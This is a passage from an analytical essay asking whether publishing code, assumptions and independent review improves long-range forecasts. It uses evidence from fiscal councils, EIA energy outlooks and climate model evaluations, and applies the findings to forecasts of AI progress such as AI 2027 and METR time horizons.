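A few experiments use forecasts about AI itself. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned American adults to read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read the early dates weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. They expected automation slightly sooner, but their support for measures such as retraining hardly changed.

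The 2060 forecast caused more worry about losing jobs within the next decade than the 2026 forecast, according to ScienceBlog. Menon and Zhang suspect that many people found the 2026 date hard to believe. If so, forecasters who give the most urgent warnings would benefit most from showing their evidence. The experiment can't confirm this, because it varied the date and not the evidence behind it.

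Experience with AI may also make people harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with master's-level knowledge of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work, who rated statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings significantly changed their beliefs.

A general audience changed its views much more at a Harvard book talk, which included a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk if developers proceed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38). The survey compared the audience's answers before and after the event, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speakers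 or the occasion. It also can't show how long the change lasted.

These three studies of beliefs about AI measured whether people found a risk more likely or more worrying. None varied whether a forecast came with data, code or named reviewers.

### From short questions to long-range models

The IARPA tournament gave participants over 130 questions and frequent results to learn from. Individuals held accountable for both accuracy and process did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone. The researchers thought their findings were most relevant to forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead. Since nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, the closest substitute for outcome accountability is probably to reward forecasters for accuracy on yearly questions about compute and benchmarks, and for documenting their long-range model well.

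Expertise may also help less over long periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to borders. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, an advantage that forecasters of AI compute don't have.

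Long-range models are also much more complicated than the answers in these experiments. Participants in the IARPA tournament wrote short explanations for individual probabilities. Exchanging such explanations might never have revealed the bug in the AI 2027 code, so experiments on written explanations may understate the value of publishing code.

A direct test would randomly assign modelling teams to publish their work or keep it private, then wait for the outcomes. Suppose publishing improved accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, the same as the gap between the accuracy and process groups. Researchers would need about

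15.7 / 0.23² ≈ 300

teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. There are nowhere near 600 independent teams building AI timelines models.

Researchers could test how documentation affects reviewers' ability to find errors by planting some in a timelines model and giving some reviewers the code, some the equations and some only a written summary. Within weeks, they could count how many errors each group found and measure how far correcting them moved the forecast date. They could also show readers the flawed and corrected models, with and without the code and the reviewers' names, and ask how much they trust each one. If documentation raised trust in both models equally, it would not be helping readers tell a good forecast from a bad one.

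## Results of documentation and review in other forecasting fields

Governments and scientists have published long-range forecasts of budgets, energy and climate for decades, and many of the outcomes are now known. These records are useful because nobody can run an experiment with hundreds of AI modelling teams. Budgets offer the best comparison because only some countries have an independent reviewer. In the other fields, researchers usually have only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they can work out how the forecasts went wrong but can't easily tell whether documentation improved them.

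### Budget forecasts and fiscal councils

Finance ministries have a reason to forecast fast growth and small deficits, since optimistic numbers make spending plans look affordable. Many countries have therefore created independent fiscal councils, non-partisan public bodies that check the government's figures. In *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), the European Commission counted 31 of them. Five produce the economic forecast behind the budget, and another 14 endorse the government's own forecast. The median council has 6.5 staff, but Spain's has 67 and Germany's about one, so the amount of review can vary widely between countries.

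Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, studied forecasts that 27 EU governments had submitted since 1999. In the raw data, forecasts of the budget balance (before interest payments) were less optimistic where a council existed, by about 0.7% of GDP. But two-thirds of the world's councils started work after 2007, so this comparison partly reflects the dates. The researchers then compared each country with itself over time and removed shocks that hit every country in the same year. These are their baseline estimates, in percentage points of growth or of GDP:

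| What the council might change | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Optimism of budget forecasts | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Size of errors in budget forecasts | −1.13 | 0.60 |

Only the last effect is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 2.3 points to roughly no change. With an extra year allowed for councils to take effect, budget forecasts also become less optimistic, but this effect is only weakly significant. These results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that councils seem to eliminate optimistic bias in budget forecasts.

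The main confounder is that countries that adopt a fiscal council may differ from those that don't. A government that creates one may already be repairing its finances or improving its statistics. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their civil services, but not for reforms made at the same time as the council. EU law led many governments to adopt councils, which reduces self-selection, but the same legislation also set new requirements for budget rules and forecasting. Beetsma and colleagues looked for a factor that affects whether a country has a council without otherwise affecting its forecasts, but found none that was suitable.

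In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) study a larger sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because councils began at different dates, they can compare the change in forecast errors in countries that adopted a council with the change over the same years in countries that hadn't. For example, if the average error fell from 2.0 to 1.2 points in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.6 in the second, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 0.4 points. They find that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, and revenue and spending forecasts improved after four to five.

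This is probably the best evidence in any field that outside review makes real forecasts more accurate. It depends on the assumption that errors in the adopting countries would otherwise have followed the same path as errors elsewhere. It also doesn't fully agree with the earlier results, since Metz and colleagues found that growth forecasts improved the quickest, while Beetsma and colleagues found no effect on them.

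Lorenti, Mora-Ruano and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors in the Eurozone*, reach a different conclusion using data from 11 eurozone countries between 1999 and 2020. They account for the European Central Bank's policy with a "shadow rate", an estimated interest rate that also reflects measures such as bond purchases. With this included, monetary policy is associated with more prudent budget projections, but fiscal councils are not. Many councils opened in the same years that the bank took its most unusual measures, so their effects are hard to separate.

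More prudent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. Cronin and McQuinn (2021), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, found that growth forecasts were too pessimistic under the reformed EU rules. If a reform moves the typical forecast from one percentage point too high to one percentage point too low, it removes the optimism but leaves the error just as large.

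Review seems to help most where forecasters are most tempted to be optimistic. Cronin and McInerney (2024), in *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States*, examined 24 countries from 2008 to 2019 and found that multi-year budget frameworks tended to have the strongest restraining effect on the most optimistic forecasts. According to *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, independent budget forecasts reduced optimism among governments that were already over the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP.

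Rules can also give forecasters a reason to bias their forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues found that stricter budget rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because a government can comply on paper by forecasting a small deficit. Similarly, an AI developer would be tempted to forecast a later date for a dangerous capability if forecasting an early one brought stricter duties.

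### Energy outlooks and self-scoring

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistical agency, publishes long-range projections and the assumptions behind them in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The EIA also compares its old projections with outcomes, and few forecasters have documented and scored their own work for as long.

The size of the errors depends heavily on the subject. In EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of projections up to 2011, the average error was 5.2% for petroleum consumption but 33% for the price of crude oil. Some errors were nearly always in the same direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014) reports that 93.3% of projections overestimated energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even though the projections aren't independent because successive editions cover many of the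 same years.

In its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), EIA attributes much of the error to its main projection's assumption that current laws stay unchanged and temporary policies end on schedule. New laws have generally reduced energy intensity, and Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power, so EIA projected too much energy use and too little renewable generation. The assumption is worth keeping because it gives lawmakers a baseline for judging new policies. But it makes the result a projection, as defined in EPIFORGE, the epidemiologists' checklist, and readers who want a forecast have to adjust it themselves.

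Other errors came from events that EIA hadn't foreseen. Better drilling techniques lowered the cost of shale gas so much that in some years production exceeded even EIA's case for abundant supply, so publishing several cases didn't help much in those years. Cheap gas also made coal use fall faster than projected.

Errors that EIA published in 2022 for electricity generated from natural gas allow a rough check on whether its projections improved. Negative numbers are underestimates, in per cent:

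| Edition | Same year | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −14.0 | −14.4 | −11.5 |
| 2016 | −3.5 | 2.0 | −12.3 |
| 2017 | 6.8 | −5.6 | −16.6 |
| 2018 | −9.5 | −10.6 | −15.5 |
| 2019 | −7.7 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

The two-year-ahead projections were at least 11% too low in four consecutive editions, then almost exactly right in the next. Five editions of one series are too few to establish a trend. Even a steady improvement wouldn't prove that self-scoring caused it, because some years are easier to predict and no second agency made the same projections without scoring them.

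In its latest retrospective, EIA replaced the tables of average percentage errors with charts of how its projections changed over time. It also released a data file with selected indicators from most cases since 2005. Readers lose a convenient summary but can now calculate their own scores. The old tables also had a known flaw. The average percentage error for US net imports of natural gas rose sharply as net imports approached zero, because a miss of a given size is a larger percentage of a smaller number.

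Energy researchers have also argued that publishing assumptions isn't enough. In *The case for repeatable analysis with energy economy optimization models*, DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012) argued that nobody can, in practice, validate a model of the energy system decades ahead by waiting for the outcome, so outsiders should be able to get the code and data and run the model themselves. They reviewed twelve models and found that most could not be replicated. Stefan Pfenninger addressed a wider audience in *Energy scientists must show their workings* (*Nature*, 2017), arguing that research used to set public policy has to be open if the public is to trust it.

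The argument is convincing for reproducibility, and the bugs that outsiders found in AI 2027's code support it. But neither article measured whether open models forecast better than closed ones, and EIA's experience suggests that a forecaster can be open and still have a persistent bias for decades.

### Climate projections, as issued and adjusted

Climate projections can fail because the climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated these causes for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It first compared projected warming with temperature records up to 2017. Ten projections were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool.

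They then adjusted for inputs. They didn't re-run the old models with actual emissions, as Crox did when he put measured growth rates into Davidson's AI model. They calculated how much warming each model gave for its own inputs:

sensitivity = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. A model with the right ratio of warming to forcing can pass this test even if its emissions assumptions were wrong. Of the 17 projections, 14 were consistent with observations by this measure.

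The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also had forcing rising 27% faster than it did. Dividing one by the other gives

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for a given forcing. About a third of that may come from the comparison itself, because models report air temperature everywhere while the records use water temperature at sea, which has warmed more slowly. The rest is within the uncertainty. More than half of Hansen's error was therefore in the inputs.

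Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change:

| Projection | Skill as issued | Skill after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, most plausible | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

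The average didn't change, so adjusting for inputs didn't simply make old models look better. The number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14, but some of that rise may reflect uncertainty in past forcing, which widens the margin within which a model counts as consistent.

Mitchell's projection looks excellent as issued but mediocre after the adjustment. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air warms immediately, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean slowly absorbs, so they overestimated the warming from a given forcing. They also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so they underestimated the forcing itself. The two errors roughly cancelled, as did some of the errors in AI 2027 and in Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run.

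The method doesn't work for Hansen's low-emissions scenario. The scenario came from the same model as the other two, but its forcing stayed almost flat after 2000, and the simple ratio fails when inputs differ that much from reality. The 17 projections also cover overlapping years of one warming trend, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests. In addition, "no change" was an easy baseline to beat.

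The second test needs a record of each modeller's assumptions. Hausfather and colleagues included only early papers that gave future carbon dioxide levels as well as temperatures, and for some models they had to read the forcing off published graphs. The study can't show whether documented projections were more accurate than undocumented ones, because it excluded the undocumented ones.

AI forecasters could do the same calculation without waiting for AGI. Suppose someone predicts that training compute will triple each year and that the best score on a capabilities index will rise by 10 points a year. This implies a gain of 10 / log₁₀(3) ≈ 21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute instead grows fivefold a year and the index rises by 14 points, the actual gain is 14 / log₁₀(5) ≈ 20 points per tenfold increase. The score forecast is much too low, but almost all of the error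 comes from the compute forecast. If the forecaster had published only the 10-point prediction, readers could not tell why it was wrong.

### Technology forecasts of ten years or more

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how accurate long-range forecasts had been before relying on them for its grants. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports finding only a few systematic studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead, all with serious limitations. Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study from one of the same teams, but found it hard to learn from too.

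A common problem was vague wording. In 1964, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it could pass IQ tests and do nothing else, or if it could beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Its accuracy depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Muehlhauser gives examples but no count, so the share of old forecasts too vague to score is unknown.

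Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources the commissioned researchers found had no figures for that exact year and left the definition of a city open to dispute. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

Two of the studies he considered do report on accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The experts rated the forecasts as quite accurate, and more accurate for information technology than for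 technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

These results are encouraging but difficult to interpret. Forecasters may choose quantitative methods for subjects that already have good data and steady trends, so the subject could explain the accuracy better than the method does. It is also easier to forecast that computers will get faster than to forecast a specific breakthrough. Muehlhauser found that comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline was mostly impossible, and he wasn't convinced by the random baseline that Fye and colleagues used. He also found no sign that the people behind the most prominent long-range studies had checked their own forecasts afterward, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

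### Differences between these fields and AI

The lessons about recording a forecast are the easiest to apply to AI forecasting, because vague wording and missing probabilities cause the same problems in any field. The arguments for open code also apply.

The benefits of fiscal councils are less certain to carry over to AI forecasting. Governments forecast the same few quantities every year, and Metz and colleagues find that errors in revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to fall. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 625 times larger after four years, and forecasters may by then be predicting different benchmarks with different forecasting models. A standing reviewer would probably improve yearly forecasts of compute, spending and revenue, which keep the same definitions, more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

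Fast change also makes AI forecasts testable sooner than climate projections. Climate scientists need decades to tell a trend from natural variation, and Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short. METR's time horizons may be off by a factor of two, but at a doubling time of 131 days they grow about 48-fold in two years. A forecaster who expected half that pace would predict about sevenfold growth, which is too low by a factor of about seven and well outside the measurement uncertainty. However, this test requires the measure to stay stable for two years, which METR has not managed so far.

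Climate models also have an advantage over models of AI progress because the physics linking greenhouse gases to temperature was the same in 2017 as in 1970. A climate model that had the ratio right could therefore stay right. The relationship between compute and capability is not fixed in this way. If developers find a better training method or let models reason for longer, last year's ratio of index points to compute may no longer hold, even if it fitted the earlier data well.

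Private inputs may be the hardest difference to overcome. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that those of the European Commission and the OECD shared some of the problems in the governments' own forecasts. They suggest that the outside forecasters lacked information, tried to infer it from the governments' forecasts, and so picked up the political bias in them. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from what company leaders say could pick up the leaders' bias in the same way. Merola and Pérez thought national councils might do better because they can get closer to the data. For AI, that would mean giving reviewers access to training compute figures and internal test results, and letting them publish their findings without the company's approval.
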